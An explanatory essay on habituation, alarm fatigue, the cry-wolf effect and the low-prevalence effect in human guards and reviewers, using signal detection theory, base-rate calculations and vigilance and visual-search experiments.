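# Habituation as a security weakness: how guards and reviewers stop noticing repeated anomalies

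## What habituation is and how it differs from fatigue, inattention and distrust of alarms

Habituation is a weakening of response to a stimulus caused by its repetition, not by tired senses or muscles. Davis and Egger write in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* that practically every organism displays it. It becomes a security weakness when a person has to notice rare threats among many harmless events, because the person may have stopped reacting to such events by the time a real threat arrives. Guards also stop reacting for other reasons, including tiredness, wandering attention and well-founded distrust of the equipment. These causes look much alike from the outside but call for different remedies.

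Outdoor alarm sensors react to more than intruders. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists tumbleweed, paper and bushes among the things that trip microwave sensors, and warns that Doppler motion detectors also pick up falling rain and snow. Suppose a bush at a warehouse moves in the wind and trips the same sensor on the north fence every night. The first time, the guard takes a torch and walks out to look. By the third week, she glances at the camera and silences the buzzer without going out. The security trade calls this a nuisance alarm and her reaction complacency. *Reducing Nuisance Alarms* (Campus Security Today, 2022) uses "complacency" to mean ignoring real alarms on the assumption that they are false.

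That one word covers several processes. The guard may respond less because the buzzer has sounded so often, which is habituation. If a lorry crashes into the gate one evening and she then answers the next buzz as briskly as on her first night, the recovery of her response is called dishabituation. She may instead have learnt that the north sensor is always wrong. Researchers call a slower or less frequent response to an alarm that has often been false the false-alarm effect, or cry-wolf effect. She may also detect less as a single long watch goes on, which is the vigilance decrement. Finally, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is the low-prevalence effect.

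Suppose the owner now installs software that sorts the camera pictures, and the guard stops looking at the ones it discards because it has usually been right. This reduced checking is called automation complacency. Suppose also that the written rule still requires a walk to the fence, but nobody has made the walk since spring, and the supervisor has stopped minding because nothing has gone missing. The firm as well as the guard has now changed through normalisation of deviance, the process by which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standard because no harm has followed. The phrase comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of NASA.

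The terms "alarm fatigue" and "approval fatigue" describe working conditions more than causes. Alarm fatigue is the workplace term for responding less under a heavy load of mostly unimportant alarms, whatever the cause. Approval fatigue is the same decline in people who must approve one action after another, such as a guard who presses a key to admit each delivery van.

### The characteristics of habituation

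The standard account of habituation goes back to a 1966 review by Thompson and Spencer, who collected nine features that habituation shows across many species. Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) gives a shortened version of the list.

The response shrinks with each repetition, usually along a negative exponential curve, so the early repetitions reduce it the most. For example, a guard might spend 60 seconds on the sensor's first trip and a fifth less on each one after that. She would spend 48 seconds on the second trip, about 25 on the fifth and about 6 on the eleventh, losing about nine tenths of her response in less than two weeks. Further trips still have an effect after the response levels off, since they can delay its later recovery.

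Responses decline faster when stimuli are frequent than when they are widely spaced, and faster when stimuli are weak than when they are strong. A very intense stimulus may produce no visible decline at all. However, Davis and Egger describe two startle experiments that found the reverse in later tests. Davis (1970) exposed rats to startling stimuli at short or long intervals, then tested all of them at the same interval. The rats exposed at long intervals showed the larger decrease. Davis and Wagner (1968) tested all their animals at the same intensity and found a greater change in those that had earlier received the strong stimulus. These results give a site manager reason to doubt that a sensor that trips once a night does less damage than one that trips every ten minutes, or that a louder buzzer would solve the problem.

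Groves and Thompson (1970) proposed the dual-process theory as an explanation. A novel or intense stimulus triggers both habituation and sensitisation (an increase in responsiveness), and the visible response is their net result. Sensitisation may fade sooner, revealing the habituation. For the fence, this would mean that a once-a-night alarm takes longer to lose its effect on the guard, but that the loss then lasts longer. A louder buzzer might keep her responding for a while but still leave her more habituated than she appears.

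That application is an extrapolation, because startle is a reflex, whereas a guard decides whether to walk to the fence. According to Lloyd and colleagues, the list of characteristics comes mostly from stimuli that directly elicit a response. They see no reason in principle why it should not also describe behaviour that people or animals produce for its consequences, but they offer this as a set of predictions to test.

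Habituation also spreads to similar stimuli. Thompson and Spencer stressed this spread, while the emphasis in the 2009 list is on its limits, because the decline remains partly specific to the original stimulus. The spread hardly matters at the north fence, where a bush and a burglar set off the same buzzer. It matters more at the south fence, where the sensor may have an excellent record but uses a similar tone. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can also be specific to the context where it occurred, so the same guard might respond afresh to the same buzzer at another post.

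If the stimulus stops for a time, the response recovers at least partly, so the guard should respond somewhat more briskly after a windless week. After several rounds of decline and recovery, though, the response declines faster or further, and some of the effects last for days or weeks. This persistence, called long-term habituation, is the tenth characteristic. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in people who viewed computer warnings over five days. Participants' attention fell within a session and partly recovered by the next day, but still declined across the week.

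In dishabituation, a different event restores the response without a pause. In Davis and Egger's example, a cat that has stopped turning its head towards a bell may turn again after a mouse has run past. The intervening event usually has to be strong. Stahlman and colleagues (2011) tested crabs that had stopped withdrawing from a visual predator. A noise of 89 decibels for 10 seconds did not reliably restore the withdrawal, but a noise of 95 decibels for 50 seconds did. The researchers raised loudness and duration together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The more often the intervening event occurs, the less response it restores. A surprise drill at the warehouse might sharpen the guard's response to the buzzer the first time but do little by the tenth.

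### Telling habituation from tiredness, inattention and distrust

The scoping review *Habituation to pain* recounts that earlier researchers called the same decline "adaptation", "extinction" or "fatigue". The last term survives in "alarm fatigue". Unlike the older terms, the modern definition excludes sensory adaptation, in which the sense organ becomes less sensitive, and motor fatigue, in which repeated use exhausts the muscles.

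Experimenters can rule both out in the cat. Electrical recordings from the first relay in its auditory system show the same activity after many rings as before, so its ear still detects the bell. The cat still turns its head fully in response to a different stimulus, so its muscles still work. And it responds to the bell again once the mouse has run past, which neither a dulled ear nor a tired neck would explain.

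An employer could apply similar checks at the guard post. If the guard can report that the buzzer sounded, her hearing is not the problem. If she gets up at once for the telephone or a knock at the door, she is not simply exhausted or absorbed in a film on her phone, because either would slow those responses too. A decline in response confined to the buzzer and similar sounds points to habituation or to distrust of that alarm.

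Habituation and distrust are harder to separate, because the same history usually produces both, and real guards will often show some of each. Suppose the owner cuts down the bush, fits a better sensor and tells the guard so, but keeps the old tone. If distrust was the cause and she believes the owner, her response should recover straight away, while habituation to the tone would persist. Suppose instead that the owner changes only the tone. Habituation should then lift, at least for some nights, but distrust should stay, since she knows that the sensor is as bad as ever.

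Asking the guard is a poor substitute for such a test. Vance and colleagues describe habituation as involuntary and outside conscious awareness, so they reject self-report as a way to measure it. A guard can say that she distrusts the north sensor, but she may also sincerely say that she takes every alarm seriously even though she now looks at the screen for half as long as she once did.

Vance and colleagues also distinguish habituation from habit. A habit is a learned sequence of acts that a cue sets off automatically, such as reaching for the silence button when the buzzer starts, whereas habituation affects how much the guard notices the buzzer. They treat habituation as non-associative learning, which doesn't require pairing the stimulus with anything else. Dissegna and colleagues review context effects that suggest this is too simple in some cases, and Davis and Egger observe that theories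 of long-term habituation also end up appealing to association. It is therefore unclear whether a guard has habituated to the buzzer in general or only to hearing it in a particular hut at a particular hour.

The table compares habituation with fatigue, inattention and distrust of alarms. The last column lists remedies inferred from the definitions, which is weaker support than a record of success.

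| Process | Who changes | Over what time | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | One person, towards one stimulus and others like it | Repetitions, over minutes to weeks | A pause, a changed signal or a strong different event |
| Vigilance decrement | One person, towards the whole watch | A single watch | A rest or a handover |
| Low-prevalence effect | One person, towards a kind of target | As long as the target stays rare | More frequent targets |
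| False-alarm effect | One person, towards one source of alarms | The alarm's track record | A more accurate alarm, and proof of it |
| Automation complacency | The person who checks a system | A run of correct results | Errors that the person sees the system make |
| Normalisation of deviance | An organisation | Often months or years | A decision to enforce the standard or openly revise it |

### Hits, misses and the criterion

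Every process in the table can lead a guard to let an intruder pass. Signal detection theory provides a way to examine what changed in the guard beforehand. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain the method in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. It applies wherever an observer must tell two kinds of item apart.

A hit is a real threat that the observer reports, and a miss is one that she passes as harmless. A false alarm is a harmless item that she treats as a threat, and a correct rejection is one that she lets pass. The term "false alarm" can be confusing at a guard post, because both the sensor and the guard can raise one. When the bush trips the sensor, the false alarm is the sensor's. The guard raises her own only if she then looks at the picture and reports an intruder.

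The theory assumes that each item gives the observer some amount of evidence. Intruders give more on average than bushes do, but a bush can look very like a crouching man, and the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is how well she can tell threats from harmless items. Its usual measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is how much evidence she demands before she calls something a threat, and its measure, c, is zero when she leans neither way and positive when she leans towards "nothing there". With H for the share of threats that she reports and F for the share of harmless items that she reports, the formulas are:

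d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.16 becomes about −1.

Suppose the warehouse owner tests the guard on 1,000 recorded camera clips, 100 of which show an intruder. The base rate, meaning the share of all items that are real threats, is 10 per cent, far higher than in a quiet warehouse. In the invented counts below, the first column shows her results in her first week, and the other two show two possible results a year later.

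| | First week | A year later, lower sensitivity | A year later, stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 84 | 69 | 69 |
| Misses | 16 | 31 | 31 |
| False alarms | 144 | 279 | 61 |
| Correct rejections | 756 | 621 | 839 |
| d′ | 1.99 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| c | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Misses rise from 16 to 31 in both of the later columns, so lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion can be distinguished only by also counting false alarms. With lower sensitivity, the guard mistakes bushes for people and people for bushes more often, and her false alarms nearly double. With a stricter criterion, she sees as well as before but wants more proof, and her false alarms fall by more than half.

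Confusing a change in criterion with a loss of sensitivity can lead to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a work shift goes on. This usually happens because their criterion changes, and the remedies based on that finding would fail if declining sensitivity were the cause. Stanislaw and Todorov also recall that in 1949 the radiologist Garland described how colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, which was disturbing and puzzling until differing criteria were found to be partly responsible. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a lenient criterion first and re-examine the positive ones with a strict one.

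d′ is independent of the criterion only if both ranges of evidence follow normal curves of equal spread, and a plain yes-or-no test cannot show whether they do. Small samples also cause problems. A guard who catches all five intruders in a short test has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The most common correction replaces the 1 with 0.9.

The larger difficulty at a working fence is that years may pass without an intruder. The log then records only how the guard treated harmless trips, so her hit rate is unknown. If she raises fewer needless alerts than last year, she may have become better at recognising the bush or merely more reluctant to report anything, and her employer would probably welcome the change either way. One way to find out is to use planted test items, which are known threats or errors put into the normal stream to see whether the reviewer catches them.

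Habituation can lower a guard's sensitivity, raise her criterion, or both. If she now looks at the screen for one second instead of ten, she takes in less evidence, and her sensitivity should fall. If she looks for as long as before but needs stronger evidence before she responds, her criterion has risen. Distrust of the sensor works mainly through the criterion, and may be quite rational, since the best criterion depends on the base rate and on the harm each kind of error does. In brain scans by Vance and colleagues, areas that process vision responded less to repeated warnings, and the researchers concluded that people may not even notice that a warning is new. This suggests a loss of evidence, but only tentatively, because a scan does not measure d′. If habituation does reduce the evidence a guard takes in, an order to take every alarm seriously could lower her criterion and send her out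 to the fence more often, but it would not by itself make her better at telling the man from the bush.

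## Why ignoring a routine alarm can be reasonable, and when it is not

Whether the guard is right to distrust the north sensor depends on how rare intruders are as well as how good the sensor is.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose the warehouse has one intrusion in every 10,000 hours, or about one in fourteen months. The sensor goes off in 99 per cent of the hours with an intruder and in 1 per cent of the hours without one. Over 10,000 hours the guard will hear about 100 false alarms, or one every four days, and on average 0.99 true ones. With I for an intruder and A for an alarm, the chance that an alarm is true is:

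P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

= 0.0001 × 0.99 / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

So about 99 of every 100 alarms are false, even though the sensor is right in 99 per cent of hours. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, works through the same figures for a medical test and says the result surprised him. The base-rate fallacy is leaving the base rate out of such estimates.

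Axelsson then applies the calculation to a small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records a day. He assumes two attacks a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If a detector catches all the traces and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are true. If it catches only 70 per cent of the traces, the share is still 58 per cent. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of alarms are true, even with perfect detection. The false-alarm rate therefore affects the share of true alarms far more than the detection rate does. Likewise, at the north fence, a sensor that caught every intruder would hardly change that share, but one with a tenth as many false alarms would raise it from 1 per cent to 9 per cent.

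*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) returns to Axelsson's argument and concludes that researchers should analyse false alarms as closely as true ones, which at the warehouse would mean finding the bush that sets off the alarm.

### How much evidence to demand

A one-in-a-hundred chance of a burglar may still justify a two-minute walk. Whether it does depends on what a wasted walk costs and what a missed burglar costs. If correct answers count as zero, the guard should go out when the expected cost of staying in is the larger of the two:

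p × P(evidence | threat) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × P(evidence | harmless) × cost of a false alarm

Here p is the base rate, and the false alarm is the guard's own, a needless walk. Rearranging gives a threshold for the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is a threat than if there is none. The best threshold is:

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

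The north sensor's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.01, or 99. The table compares this ratio with β for four invented sets of costs and base rates.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in wasted walks | β | Does the alarm alone justify a walk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | 1,000 | No |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 101 | No, but only just |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1 | Yes |

In the second row, the two choices are nearly equal. The average loss, measured in wasted walks, is 0.99 for going out and 0.97 for staying in. An employer who accepted those figures could hardly blame the guard for either policy.

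The best threshold can be so strict that an attentive guard looks careless. If she judged pictures alone, with the d′ of 1.99 from her first week, and β were 101, her best criterion c would be ln β / d′, or about 2.3. She would then catch only about 9 per cent of intruders, compared with 84 per cent at a β of 1.

A glance at the camera before deciding whether to walk can change the calculation. She needs a ratio of 101, and the alarm already provides 99. A picture even slightly more likely with an intruder than without one would therefore be enough to justify the walk, as long as it adds evidence of its own and does not merely show the bush that tripped the sensor. This means it may be unreasonable to skip the camera even when it is reasonable not to walk. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar problem on computer networks, where acting on every signal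 is expensive and ignoring them all makes the system useless. It proposes rules based on waiting times as a middle course.

### How people come to discount alarms

Few guards calculate β, but habituation can lead them to the same behaviour without weighing the consequences. In the Soviet psychologist Evgeny Sokolov's comparator account, the nervous system builds a model of a repeated stimulus, and the brain checks each new stimulus against that model. The encyclopedia entry *Orienting Reflex Habituation* explains that a stimulus that fits the model draws no orienting response, meaning that attention does not turn towards it, while one that does not fit draws a response that grows with the mismatch.

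*The orienting reflex to changes in a conceptual stimulus dimension* (1970) reports a test of this idea on 48 people. They saw ten numbers in order and then one that was 1 or 11 places out of sequence, while the experimenters recorded the skin's electrical response. The response depended mainly on how far the number was out of place, and the direction made no difference. The nervous system had apparently modelled the order of the numbers as well as their appearance. Some psychologists reject Sokolov's account because they think a change draws a response only if the person considers it significant.

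If Sokolov was right, guards notice what surprises them, which is an unreliable guide to danger. A burglar sets off the same buzzer as a bush, so after enough false alarms the burglar's buzz matches what the guard has learned to expect. Whether the guard notices it also does not depend on how much harm a missed burglar could do.

People also discount alarms that have proved wrong before. Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, studied this false-alarm effect in a series of experiments. He examined the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat and people's efforts to protect themselves, and he tried to restore credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarms. He also distinguished between naive dangers, such as a storm that comes whether or not people listen to forecasts, and cynical ones, such as a burglar who waits until the guard has stopped responding to alarms.

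Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students showed probability matching: they answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. The other 10 per cent or so answered all or none. Bliss's dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), gives the same number of students and the same percentages, so the two works probably describe one experiment. The dissertation also reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had modest effects on the responses.

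Matching, or answering alarms in proportion to how often they are true, is a poor policy for someone who cannot tell which ones are true. If a quarter of alarms are true, ignoring them all is right 75 per cent of the time, whereas answering a random quarter is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* describes people matching in many kinds of choices, even when this lowers their total reward. A guard who matched at the north fence would answer one alarm in a hundred, chosen at random, and would meet about one in a hundred of the burglars that the sensor detects. She should answer every alarm if missing a burglar would do great harm, and none if the harm would be small enough.

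Later experiments suggest that matching is less universal than Bliss and colleagues found. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant in which between 10 and 90 per cent of alarms were true. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so the best policy was to answer every alarm if more than half were true and none if fewer were. At the lower reliabilities, the average response rates looked like matching, but many individual records did not. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least nine tenths of them, 16 answered some, and 3 answered nearly all.

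Whether people can check an alarm may explain part of the disagreement. Manzey and colleagues cite a later review in which Bliss found all-or-none responding in at most 12 per cent of people when they could check alarms, and in up to 52 per cent when they could not. In Manzey and colleagues' own second experiment, participants could compare each alarm with the underlying data, though this took time from another task, and they ignored far fewer alarms. This benefit remained when checking took more work, but adding a further task did affect it.

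These results are milder than Axelsson expected. He had no experiments on computer intrusion to draw on, so he inferred from studies of power stations, mills and ships that most operators would stop trusting a device at all once half its alarms were false. In the study by Manzey and colleagues, the seven participants who followed a mixed strategy when half the alarms were false still answered about two thirds of the alarms on average.

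### Where the reasonable policy fails

The case for ignoring the north sensor depends on the guard knowing its record of false alarms, how often intrusions happen, and the consequences of checking or ignoring an alarm. She can be wrong about each of these, and ignoring alarms makes some of these errors harder to discover.

A guard who walks out and finds nothing learns at once that the alarm was false. If she stays in while a prowler tries the door, finds it locked and leaves, she learns nothing and will probably count it as another false alarm. The briefing note *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that members of the public sometimes mistake near misses for false alarms, and the reverse. Suppose prowlers caused 3 of the last 100 alarms. A guard who ignored all 100 would believe that every one was false and feel justified in ignoring the next. The students in the chemical plant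 experiment had much better information, because a buzzer sounded after each wrong decision during practice and the experimenters then showed them the alarm system's actual record.

A guard can also wrongly apply the rule to other alarms. Say the south sensor detects as many intruders as the north sensor but gives a false alarm only once in 10,000 hours. Half of its alarms are then true, and its likelihood ratio is 9,900, far above a β of 101, so a guard would be wrong to ignore it like the north sensor. *False alarms and near misses* cites research in which people sometimes reinterpreted warnings as benign after repeated false alarms. It is less clear whether false alarms also affect behavior when no alarm sounds. According to Manzey and colleagues, some studies found that false alarms only made people respond less to alarms, while others found that they also changed how much people relied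 on the system when it was silent.

The right response also depends on whose losses are counted. The guard has to walk in the rain, but the owner loses the stock. If a missed burglar troubles her only ten times as much as a wasted walk, her β is 1,000 and she should stay in. If a missed burglar is 10,000 times as bad for the owner as a wasted walk, his β is 1 and he would want her to go out every time. Both are reasoning correctly, but from different losses. A guard can also err by responding too often. If she fears dismissal for a single miss, she may send out patrols that are no trouble to her but expensive for the owner.

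An adversary can undo the calculation by changing the base rate. Axelsson repeats security lore from 1948 that an attacker should try to get past an alarm while the building is in normal use, because staff who are used to false alarms will be laxer if he trips it. A burglar can also cause false alarms himself by shaking the fence every night for a week. The guard's log will still show one intrusion in 10,000 hours, but that rate dates from before burglars knew she stayed inside. If the rate rises to one in 100 hours once they find out, β falls from 101 to 1 with no change in the sensor. Axelsson points out that software that learns what is normal has a similar weakness, because an attacker may gradually train it to treat his activity as normal.

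### When attention is the scarce resource

So far we have assumed that each alarm takes a fixed amount of effort to answer. But answering one alarm may also leave a reviewer less able to judge the next, which would be another reason to skip some. The following model illustrates this with invented figures.

A reviewer has 200 items to check, of which 10 are dangerous, scattered at random. She catches every dangerous item among the first 50 she sees. After that, her reliability drops by one percentage point per item until it reaches 20 per cent at the 130th item, where it stays. Her reliability over the whole pile averages 55.8 per cent, so she catches about 5.6 of the 10. If a filter instead passes her only 60 items, including 8 of the dangerous ones, her reliability averages 99.1 per cent and she catches about 7.9.

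| What she reviews | Dangerous items she sees | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|
| All 200, in random order | 10 | 5.6 |
| The filtered 60 only | 8 | 7.9 |
| The filtered 60 first, then the other 140 | 10 | 8.7 |

The filter works better than the full review, even though it discards two dangerous items that nobody will see. Putting the suspicious items first works better still, if the reviewer can be persuaded to check the rest.

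This result depends on the steep decline in her reliability. If it never fell below 80 per cent, she would catch about 8.6 of the dangerous items by reviewing everything in random order, and the filter would lower that number. Even with the original decline, the filter is worth using only if it passes at least 6 of the 10 dangerous items on to her, and an adversary who learns how it works could make sure it discards his. The model leaves out breaks, a second reviewer and the consequences of her false alarms. Experiments on rare targets and records of code review are a better guide to how steeply real people's reliability declines.

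Computer scientists have built the same idea into software. In "learning to defer", a program decides for each item whether to classify it alone or pass it to a person, and earlier versions assumed that the person's accuracy never changed. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption. Their method, FALCON, counts the items that the person has already handled, written ρ, and learns when to pass on another. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

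accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − m)))

Here m is the workload at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its peak to its floor, and k sets how sharply it falls. In one example, the person's accuracy starts at 90 per cent, peaks at 100 and falls towards 70. The program is rewarded for each correct answer, whether it or the person gives it, and must keep the person's share of the work within set limits. It therefore learns to refer items to the person where help matters most. On four collections of images, including colon tissue and mouse bone, FALCON was generally more accurate than four earlier methods at every division of the work.

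Zhang and colleagues simulated all the human answers in these tests from their curve, so the results show what a program can gain if people do tire in this way, without showing that they do. In the simulation, only items sent to the person add to the load, and nobody recovers before the session ends. The simulated person is equally likely to err on easy and hard images, and does not grow careless from relying on a program that is usually right. The score also counts all errors equally, whereas in security work a few misses may matter far more than many needless alerts.

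### Observations that separate justified trust from lost attention

Besides replacing the sensor or changing its tone, the owner can test whether the guard is still weighing the evidence by changing something else that should affect her decision.

He could tell her that the north bay holds a valuable consignment tonight. If that makes a miss ten times as costly, β falls from about 101 to about 10, and the alarm alone justifies a walk. A guard who has been weighing costs should then start going out, but one who has lost attention may sincerely agree that tonight matters and still sit through the buzzer. Urgency had a modest effect in Bliss's experiment, which suggests that people do weigh such things to some extent, so it would be a bad sign if her behavior didn't change at all.

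He could also ask her what share of each sensor's alarms are true. The students in the chemical plant estimated this fairly accurately after 100 practice trials, except where the alarms were nearly always or nearly never true. If the guard's estimates match the maintenance records, and she answers the south sensor far more readily than the north, her distrust fits the evidence. If she answers both equally rarely, she distrusts the south sensor more than the evidence supports.

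The owner learns more from planted tests if the guard first writes down which alarms she will ignore and what would make her go out. Suppose her rule is to skip the walk unless the camera shows a person, and the owner sends a colleague to stand in view of it. If she doesn't react, she has broken her own rule, which suggests her attention has lapsed. If the colleague hides behind the bush and she stays in, she has followed the rule, and the owner learns only that it can miss an intruder. He should run such tests sparingly, because frequent tests make it more likely that any given alarm was set off by a person, which gives even an attentive guard reason to go out on weaker evidence.

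The timing of a guard's responses can also help show whether she is ignoring alarms for good reason or has stopped noticing them. If the sensor is as reliable at four in the morning as at ten in the evening, and burglars are as common, a reasoned policy should produce about the same response rate at both hours. A rate that falls through the night and recovers after a break suggests that her attention is failing. A steady low rate does not rule out habituation, though, because long-term habituation can last from one shift to the next.

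Finally, the owner can make checking almost effortless by putting the live picture beside the silence button. A guard who skipped checks to avoid a long walk for little benefit should then look at the picture before she silences the alarm. If she has nothing else to do and still doesn't look, the effort of checking no longer explains why.

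## Laboratory experiments on long watches and rare targets

In a laboratory, unlike at a working fence, the experimenter plants every target and so can count the misses. Psychologists have used such experiments to study long watches and rare targets, both of which a night guard faces at once.

### Long watches

*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* traces this research to the Second World War, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected less the longer they monitored. His laboratory version, the clock test, used a blank dial with one pointer that moved a step every second. A dozen times in each half-hour of a two-hour watch, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly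 a quarter in each later one.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes this vigilance decrement. Some think watching is hard, stressful work that uses up mental resources, while others think it is too dull to hold attention. They also disagree about whether watchers become less sensitive to targets or adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that the usual tasks produce too few false alarms for researchers to distinguish the two.

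Suppose a guard reports 90 per cent of intruders in the first half of a test and 80 per cent in the second, and never mistakes any of the 200 bushes in each half for a man. The usual correction counts her zero false alarms as half of one, so d′, the measure of how well she tells intruders from bushes, falls from 4.09 to 3.65. She may only have become more reluctant to report anything. That would normally reduce her false alarms too, but they were already at zero.

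*The vigilance decrement*, a 2025 review of 75 years of research, describes how Thomson and colleagues tested this possibility. Participants watched a stream of words and responded to any that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For the other group, some named creatures without four legs, which are easier to mistake for targets. These lures appeared as often as the targets. When the researchers analysed all responses together, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and adopt a stricter criterion. When they compared only targets with lures, the criterion still shifted but sensitivity did not decline.

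*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) reports a similar view, that people demand stronger evidence more because of motivation and effort than because of tired perception. McCarley and Yamani (2021) argued for a mixture of causes: a stricter criterion, some loss of sensitivity and more frequent lapses, when the observer takes in nothing. Varying the strength of the signal helps to separate these causes, because a strict criterion mainly makes observers miss faint targets, whereas a lapse makes them miss strong and faint ones alike. A guard who overlooks a man standing under a lamp has probably lapsed, since even a very strict criterion would rarely lead the guard to dismiss such a clear target.

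The evidence that observers adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target is firmer than the evidence that they lose sensitivity, because much of the evidence for lost sensitivity comes from tasks with hardly any false alarms.

### Rare targets

In most vigilance experiments the signal soon disappears, but Wolfe (2016) notes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that the X-ray image of a bag stays on the screen until the screener moves on. The screener can look again, so a momentary lapse need not cause a miss.

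Screeners can also miss targets because they are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked 12 people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects that resembled X-rayed luggage. The observers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. They still missed more of the rare targets when the same search included common ones, overlooking 11 per cent of the most common kind, 25 per cent of a less common kind and 52 per cent of the rarest.

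Later experiments found this low-prevalence effect in many other tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists searches for letters, driving hazards, skin lesions and a horizontal line among vertical ones. An online game tested much rarer targets. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players who searched bags for 78 kinds of illegal item found 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap.

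Professional searchers show the effect too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 US transportation security officers on five blocks of bags. In the fourth block, half the bags contained a threat and the officers learnt after each answer whether they were right. In the other four, at most 5 per cent of the bags contained a threat and the officers received no feedback. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that the officers detected threats better in the fourth block and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Because threats and feedback increased together, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The officers were also new to the job, so the results may not apply to experienced screeners.

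In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested experienced specialists in a hospital screening service. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer. According to Wolfe, the miss rate in the clinic was about 30 per cent, more than double the rate in the session. He suggests that rarity may account for perhaps half of the cancers missed in screening. This estimate is tentative because the session differed from the clinic in more than the proportion of cancers.

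### Hurried keypresses

Wolfe and colleagues proposed that observers who keep finding nothing give up each search sooner, often before they reach the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suggested instead that observers may see the rare target but be so used to pressing the "absent" key that they press it before they can stop themselves.

Twenty young adults looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them could press a third key to reverse their previous answer. The table shows the misses and false alarms of the ten who did not have this option, and the misses that remained after correction for the ten who did. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the averages for the group without the option.

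| Pictures with a tool | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c | Misses with a correction key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 | 10% |

Without the correction key, misses tripled as tools became rare, while d′ hardly changed. Only the criterion seems to have shifted, though the three false-alarm rates are based on only about seven, four and six mistakes across the whole group.

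Some of that change was reasonable. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the formula for β in the previous section would put the best c at 0 when half the pictures contained a tool and at about 1.04 when 2 per cent did. The observers moved by 0.78, so they adjusted to rarity somewhat less than an ideal observer would. But they were too strict at every level, even though the experimenters had told them it was imperative not to miss a tool. At an airport, where a miss could lead to deaths, the best criterion would be far more lenient.

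Cautious judgement and pressing "absent" by reflex both lower hits and false alarms, so these figures cannot separate the two, but the results from the group with a correction key can. Before their corrections, people in that group missed 8, 19 and 27 per cent of the tools, much like the other group. Afterwards they missed 4, 10 and 10 per cent, and 94 per cent of their corrections reversed a miss.

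Response times also suggested that people often noticed their mistakes. People without the correction key answered about 160 milliseconds more slowly just after missing a rare tool than just before, although nothing on the screen had shown that they were wrong.

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not raise the error rate when people can correct themselves. That is a strong claim to base on ten people, whose miss rate still rose from 4 to 10 per cent when targets were rare. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study that small could easily fail to detect a real effect.

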